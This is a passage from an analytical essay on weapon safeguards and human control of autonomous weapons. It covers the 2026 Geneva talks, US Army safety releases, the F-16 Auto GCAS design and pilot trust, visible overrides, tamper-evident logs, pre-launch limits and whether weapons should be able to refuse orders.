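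That excuse weakens once a bypass becomes common knowledge. If a ministry learned that crews skipped the confirmation step in a fifth of launches, skipping it would arguably be part of the weapon's expected use, and a review that assumed otherwise would be hard to defend. A ministry might therefore avoid asking crews how often they skip the step.

### The talks in Geneva

States have not agreed on a treaty that would set common rules for autonomous weapons. They have discussed the subject for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed non-binding principles. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and false data. Like the American anti-tamper rule, this principle is meant to guard more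 against outsiders than against the army's own people.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Its members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an agreed set of rules and recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one finished by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, a month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations.

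Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. A plan for formal treaty negotiations from seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, failed for this reason.

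Before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status. The Red Cross wants the instrument to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

Bypassing complicates any ban on autonomous weapons that lack a working confirmation step. A maker could demonstrate the step to inspectors, but showing that armies leave it on is much harder, because an update can remove it after the inspectors have gone. A clear ban would still help, since it would at least let lawyers and officers inside an army object to the change. But a treaty that covered only the design of weapons would leave each government to regulate their use.

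### Safety releases without an expiry date

The US Army has been speeding up one of its safety checks. Before soldiers try out equipment that the Army has not formally adopted, they normally receive a safety release, a document listing the hazards, the measures against them and the remaining risk. *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation* (Sumpter, 2025) describes the changes. Sumpter is technical director of the Army Evaluation Center, which writes the releases, so hers is an insider's favourable account.

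Releases used to cover a named unit at a defined location until a set date. The Army can now issue some with a later expiry date or no expiry date, as long as nobody changes the hardware or software. It also lets lower-ranking officials sign releases, and no longer requires a release for some equipment. A single group release can cover many models of small commercial drone, but only unarmed ones on an approved list. The Center's staff wrote more than 50 releases for three large exercises and competitions, including over 34 for small drones, their payloads and equipment to counter drones.

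There is a good case for most of this. It makes sense to tie a release to the equipment's configuration rather than to a date, because equipment does not become dangerous just because a date has passed. Soldiers who wait too long for approved equipment may improvise, as Ukrainian crews did with their munitions. Releases also now give the risk of each hazard with and without the measures against it, so a commander who is thinking of dropping a measure can see how much the evaluators expect the risk to rise. Nobody could have given that information to the officers who moved the plug connections on Forrestal.

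The case against begins with unreported changes. An expiry date made someone look at the equipment again, even if nobody had admitted to altering it. Suppose that each month there is a 5 per cent chance of a change that nobody reports. After six months, the chance that the release no longer describes the equipment is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 per cent,

and after two years it is about 71 per cent. The monthly figure is invented, but drone software changes often. Sumpter does tell unit safety managers to check with the evaluators that they have the latest release, a procedural control that works only if the managers know about the change.

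Dropping the named unit and location also makes the stated use, the other half of the assurance, less specific. A drone that was acceptable on a German training range may meet different radio interference or terrain in Hawaii. The limit to unarmed drones is sensible but easy to breach in wartime, since crews in Ukraine turned the same kind of drone into a bomber. Sumpter gives no accident figures from before or after the changes, so their effect on safety is unknown.

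Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, took a similar approach to counter-drone weapons in a memorandum of 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of the weapon. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy, so some details may differ.

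Counting delay as a risk is fair, because a unit without a defence against drones can lose people while it waits. But anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, so a busy official will probably find it easier to approve. The ban on repeat reviews also relies on somebody noticing a material change, and reviewers may never learn that a crew has switched off a safeguard in the field. Where tests point to low or manageable risk, the memorandum tells officials to grant interim approvals. Some of these are time-limited, so the Pentagon has at least set a date to review those weapons again.

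## Designing controls that operators leave switched on

Reviewers would have less to worry about if crews had no reason to switch a safeguard off. Engineers came close to this with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that takes over an F-16 fighter about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

Most of the crashes that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent involve an aircraft in working order. The pilot may be disoriented, busy with something else, or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

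### Acting at the last moment

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains how the software predicts a crash. The software repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled level and pulled up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It also scans a stored map of the terrain ahead and builds a profile from the highest points. When the predicted path touches that profile, the flight controls roll the aircraft level and pull it up.

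The software checks whether an immediate pull-up would still clear the ground. If it checked only the current path, it would interrupt every strafing attack, because a pilot diving at a target is on a path into the ground for several seconds without being in danger.

A fixed minimum altitude would not work well either. If the wings are level and the speed v stays constant, an aircraft pulling out of a dive of angle γ at 5 g loses a height of

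h = (v²/g) ln[(5 − cos γ)/4].

At 250 metres a second, an aircraft loses about 210 metres of height pulling out of a 30-degree dive and about 750 metres pulling out of a 60-degree dive. A system set to act at 750 metres would act more than four seconds too early in the shallower dive.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision. When two rules conflict, the software follows the higher-ranked one. It therefore stays inactive if a recovery maneuver might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission, even though its whole purpose is to prevent crashes.

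### Why false alarms came before crashes

The ranking reflects the failure of earlier safeguards. Air Force Magazine reports that the F-16 had six earlier warning systems, which often sounded too soon and annoyed pilots, who ignored them or switched them off. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said the accident rate per flying hour had not changed. Griffin and colleagues add that extra training did not help and that experienced pilots were no less likely to crash in this way.

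A warning has to sound early enough for the pilot to hear it, understand it and move the stick, so it may sound while a pilot who is fully in control is still flying a normal attack. Software that recovers the aircraft automatically doesn't have to allow for that reaction time, so it can act later, when almost no competent pilot would still be diving.

To find that moment, pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety so that engineers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. According to Burns, pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. Auto GCAS acts when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, too little for a pilot to recover unaided. Lyons and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between when pilots stop finding a takeover annoying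 and the last moment it can work.

Pilots can also switch the system off, and Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* states that they can end an automatic recovery at any time. A disoriented pilot who is still conscious can start one too.

### What the record shows

Pilots at first showed "fierce resistance" to automatic ground collision avoidance, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides for air-accident investigators. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. The latest official count is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. An executive of Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, has claimed at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

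Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious, like the allied trainee in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. It is less certain when the pilot was awake and also pulling up, as the first pilot saved was.

The test record is good but short. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If each recovery counts as an independent trial, these results rule out only failure rates above about one in 560, at 95 per cent confidence.

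After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan wrote to the head of the US Air Force asking him to speed up the installation of the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy plans to fit the system to its Super Hornet fighters. But governments and air forces make these decisions, and a count of saves does not show how often pilots switch the system off.

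Auto GCAS also addresses an easier problem than most safeguards on weapons. It protects the person who can disable it, no enemy is trying to deceive it, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Operators have less reason to leave on a check that protects strangers near a target. Attacks also have no equivalent of the last half-second, when nearly everyone would agree that continuing is a mistake.

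### What experiments say about trust

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about Auto GCAS. The pilots said they trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also liked its recovery manoeuvre, which resembled the one they had been taught, and the two arrows on the display that move towards each other as a takeover approaches. The interviews were qualitative, and several of the researchers worked for organisations that had helped to develop or test the system.

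The same study warns that pilots might trust the system too much. A pilot who expects it to save him may fly more aggressively and could use the arrows to judge how low he can go. This would reduce the safety gain even if the system stayed on.

False alarms do not always make people abandon automation. In an F-16 simulator, Air Force pilots flew with a missile-warning sensor set to three false-alarm rates. As false alarms increased, the pilots trusted the sensor less and preferred a lower level of automation. But even those who had little trust in it chose to keep some automation. A designer could therefore offer a reduced setting, so that a crew annoyed by false alarms can turn a control down instead of off.

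In another experiment, fighter pilots supervised a group of drones, one of which was unreliable. The unreliable drone raised the pilots' workload but did not lower their trust in the others, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. This is encouraging because pilots who distrusted the whole group might have stopped using the drones that worked. However, the extra workload could leave an operator less time to notice a wrong target.

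Trusting a machine appropriately is also different from being ready to stop it. To measure readiness, researchers would have to have operators supervise realistic simulated attacks, some of them mistaken, and count how many of the mistaken ones they stopped. If each operator faced one mistaken attack, and 70 per cent stopped it with one display and 90 per cent with another, researchers would need about 60 operators for each display to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. Even a study of that size would be limited by the simulator, which cannot reproduce the fear of being shot at.

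### Safeguards that cost no time

The surest way to remove the motive for a bypass is to design a safeguard that doesn't hinder normal work. Auto GCAS intervenes only at the last moment, and a fuze lock that opens under the acceleration of launch gives the crew no extra step to skip. Such designs remove the daily burden that led sailors on Forrestal to connect rocket plugs early.

Adding automatic recovery still takes engineering work. About 1,400 older F-16s had analogue flight computers with no software to modify, so Griffin and colleagues had to design new processor cards for them. A late intervention also leaves little margin if the map or navigation data is wrong, so separate software monitors the system's health and determines whether an automatic recovery is safe.

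A safeguard that causes no problems in one kind of operation can cause serious ones in another. The arming delay on Argentina's bombs did not hinder its pilots until they had to attack from very low altitude. Designers can reduce this risk by testing safeguards in the conditions that an enemy is likely to force on crews, but they will not foresee all of those conditions.

Software on an autonomous drone could check the target against a list of protected sites during the approach, which would add no delay. This check is only a proposal, and it would miss a civilian vehicle that is on no list.

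### Overrides that show themselves

When operators sometimes need to bypass a safeguard, designers can provide an override that has a fixed scope, stays visible while it is on and records its use. The battleshort switch on a generator is a partial example. An official override gives crews less reason to improvise one, and lets engineers test the equipment with the safeguard off.

The drawbacks are an extra action in an emergency and a display that someone has to read. A timer could switch the safeguard back on, but might do so in the middle of a fight. If the crew can extend the override by pressing a button, they may soon press it out of habit.

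Showing operators the state of a safeguard helps only if they know what that state means. On John S. McCain, the crew could see that they were in backup manual mode but did not understand what protection they had lost. Puscas warns that displays meant to explain an AI system's reasoning can make the interface more complex and so weaken control. A plain message such as "target confirmation off" would probably help more than a panel of confidence scores.

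### Locks held by higher command

After 1977, the code to unlock a Minuteman missile came from higher command. A lock of this kind restrains the crew and anyone who captures the weapon, but not the headquarters that issues the code.

A lock that needs a code from headquarters can delay units in combat and sometimes leave them unable to act. If jamming cuts the link one time in five, the lock will block one in five justified attacks. A headquarters that fears this may hand out the code in advance, which defeats the purpose of the lock. After the second Patriot shooting in 2003, the batteries needed the Air Force's specific approval to fire, which effectively took them out of the fight.

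Command-held locks suit weapons that a country would use rarely and with time to decide, but they suit air defence poorly. For a long-range autonomous weapon, headquarters could release a code that expires after one mission, so the weapon would not need a link in flight. Headquarters would still decide whether to launch, but this arrangement would not let anyone stop the weapon later.

### Records that reveal tampering

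An accurate record could reveal a bypass, though it would not prevent one. In one common method, software adds a short code, called a hash, to each log entry. It calculates the hash from that entry and the previous hash. Altering an old entry changes its hash and every later one, so the latest hash will no longer match any copy that an independent office already holds.

Logging which controls are switched off takes almost no time. The Navy's engineers could have used such a log to identify torpedoes whose magnetic triggers were switched off. But an enemy who captures the log may learn where crews operate, and crews who expect punishment may disable the recorder.

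The method protects entries only after the software has made them. It cannot correct a false sensor reading, and it is useless if the recorder is broken, as the Patriot battalion's recorders were in 2003. An attack drone usually destroys its log along with itself, so the launch station would have to save the settings beforehand. No one has tested whether crews under fire would leave such a recorder running, and that probably depends on how commanders respond to the first awkward entries.

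### Limits set before launch

Puscas counts limits on a weapon's targets, area and time of operation as a form of human control. These limits continue to work when the link fails, as long as the weapon can still determine its position and the time.

The time limit matters because circumstances change. Suppose that a civilian vehicle resembling the target enters the search area once every five hours on average, at random. The chance that at least one appears during a search of t hours is

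1 − e^(−t/5).

This is about 3 per cent for a ten-minute search and about 45 per cent for a three-hour search. Doubling the area would roughly double the rate at which such vehicles appear. The numbers are invented, but they show why a short search over a small area demands less of the recognition software.

If a drone may attack only within a set area, a tank can escape by driving out of it, so commanders may draw the area larger than they need. Limits also fail if an enemy feeds the drone false satellite-navigation signals, or if someone loads software that ignores the limits, as soldiers in Ukraine did to get around the flight limits on commercial drones. Limits stored in sealed hardware would be harder to remove, but the army could not then correct a bad one quickly.

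### Quick approval of field changes

Some bypasses are sensible, and crews learn to hide them when approval is slow. A unit could instead describe its change to an on-call engineer, who would approve it for a few weeks, set a compensating control and warn other units. This would prevent a local fix from spreading before anyone had analysed it.

The Pacific torpedo campaign gives the idea some support, because the Navy found the faulty firing pin only after captains could openly switch off the magnetic trigger. An outside engineer might also have considered the two changes to Forrestal's rocket procedure together before the fire.

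The approval process needs engineers who are available during a war and who know the equipment well enough to refuse a request. Recent reforms in Ukraine and the United States have made approvals faster, but no one has yet shown that this reduces secret bypasses. A fair test would compare similar units with fast and slow approval, using unannounced equipment inspections.

### Weapons that refuse orders

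A weapon "refuses an order" when its software blocks an attack that an authorised person has ordered. Auto GCAS similarly must at times cancel the pilot's commands briefly, though the pilot can end the recovery.

One argument for letting weapons refuse orders is that soldiers must disobey clearly unlawful ones, such as an order to shoot prisoners. If a commander sends a drone instead of a soldier, that check disappears unless the designers replace it. Refusal could also catch mistakes, such as coordinates that match a hospital, and limit what a thief or an intruder can do with the weapon.

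On the other hand, a weapon that blocks its commander's orders is under less human control in the ordinary sense. Engineers and lawyers would have written its rules months earlier, without knowing the situation. An enemy who learned the rules could disguise a missile launcher as an ambulance. The American memorandum of June 2026 would probably also rule out blocking orders in this way.

Part of this objection disappears if the weapon can refuse orders to attack but not orders to stop. After a mistaken refusal, people could then choose not to use force or to use another weapon. But holding fire is not always safe, because an air-defence battery that wrongly refuses to shoot may let a missile through.

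False refusals are the bigger practical problem. Imagine 100,000 orders, of which 100 are unlawful. Software that catches 95 per cent of the unlawful orders and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the lawful ones would refuse 95 of the first kind and 999 of the second. Only

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9 per cent

of its refusals would be right. Crews would treat refusal as a nuisance activation and demand an override, and they would have a reasonable argument. For half the refusals to be right, the software could wrongly block no more than about one lawful order in 1,000.

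An army is unlikely to accept a weapon with no override. But if the same operator could override a refusal with one button, the refusal would only be a warning, and F-16 pilots learned to ignore warnings. Requiring a second officer to agree, and recording both names, would take some time but keep more of the refusal's value.

No public evidence shows that software can reliably judge in combat whether an attack is lawful. Letting software refuse an attack is easier to justify for a few conditions that a machine can check, such as an expired time limit or a location on a list of protected sites. Even these checks need testing against deception and outdated lists.

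### Human command and the lost link

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", which became the usual term for what people should keep when weapons act by themselves. Some researchers now prefer "meaningful human command". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that "control" suits machines with little autonomy and implies micromanagement.

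Hepworth and colleagues draw on mission command, in which a commander states the aim and the limits and lets subordinates decide how to achieve the aim. In Australian doctrine, a person in command has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions and leads. Control is a narrower authority over part of what others do. They concede that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts. They illustrate their concept with an imagined operation but do not test it.

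Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, had already proposed a way to apply a similar idea. Before an autonomous system is deployed, commanders would write an "advance control directive" setting out what it may do, much as patients can write an advance care directive about their treatment in case they become unable to decide. Commanders would first study the system in exercises and simulations, with fast decisions slowed down and slow missions sped up so that people could follow them. Devitt states that her chapter proposes a method but does not set the legal or operational limits that a real weapon would need.

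The medical comparison is imperfect because a patient accepts risks to himself, whereas a commander's directive puts other people at risk without their consent. A doctor at the bedside can also notice when the patient's situation differs from what his directive assumed.

When a drone loses its link, supervision during the attack ends at once, so it no longer meets the Red Cross's demand that people be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. The idea of command holds up better as an account of who is responsible, because a named officer approved the mission and its limits. But mission command also depends on a subordinate's judgement. A human who loses radio contact can still see soldiers surrendering and hold fire, while a drone has only its software and settings.

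"Control" can also include limits set before launch, and those survive too. In practice, an advance control directive would be largely a signed list of such limits. If nobody can now stop the attack, asking who is in control reveals this, while asking who is in command can still produce a reassuring answer. It is therefore better to ask about control when assessing the weapon, and about command when determining who must answer for it.

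The risk from a lost link grows with the time the weapon flies without it. If a drone meets a civilian lookalike once every five hours on average, its chance of meeting one is about 0.3 per cent in the last 50 seconds of its approach and 45 per cent over three hours. An officer could reasonably sign a directive allowing 50 seconds of flight without the link, but the same approval would be a much weaker safeguard for three hours.
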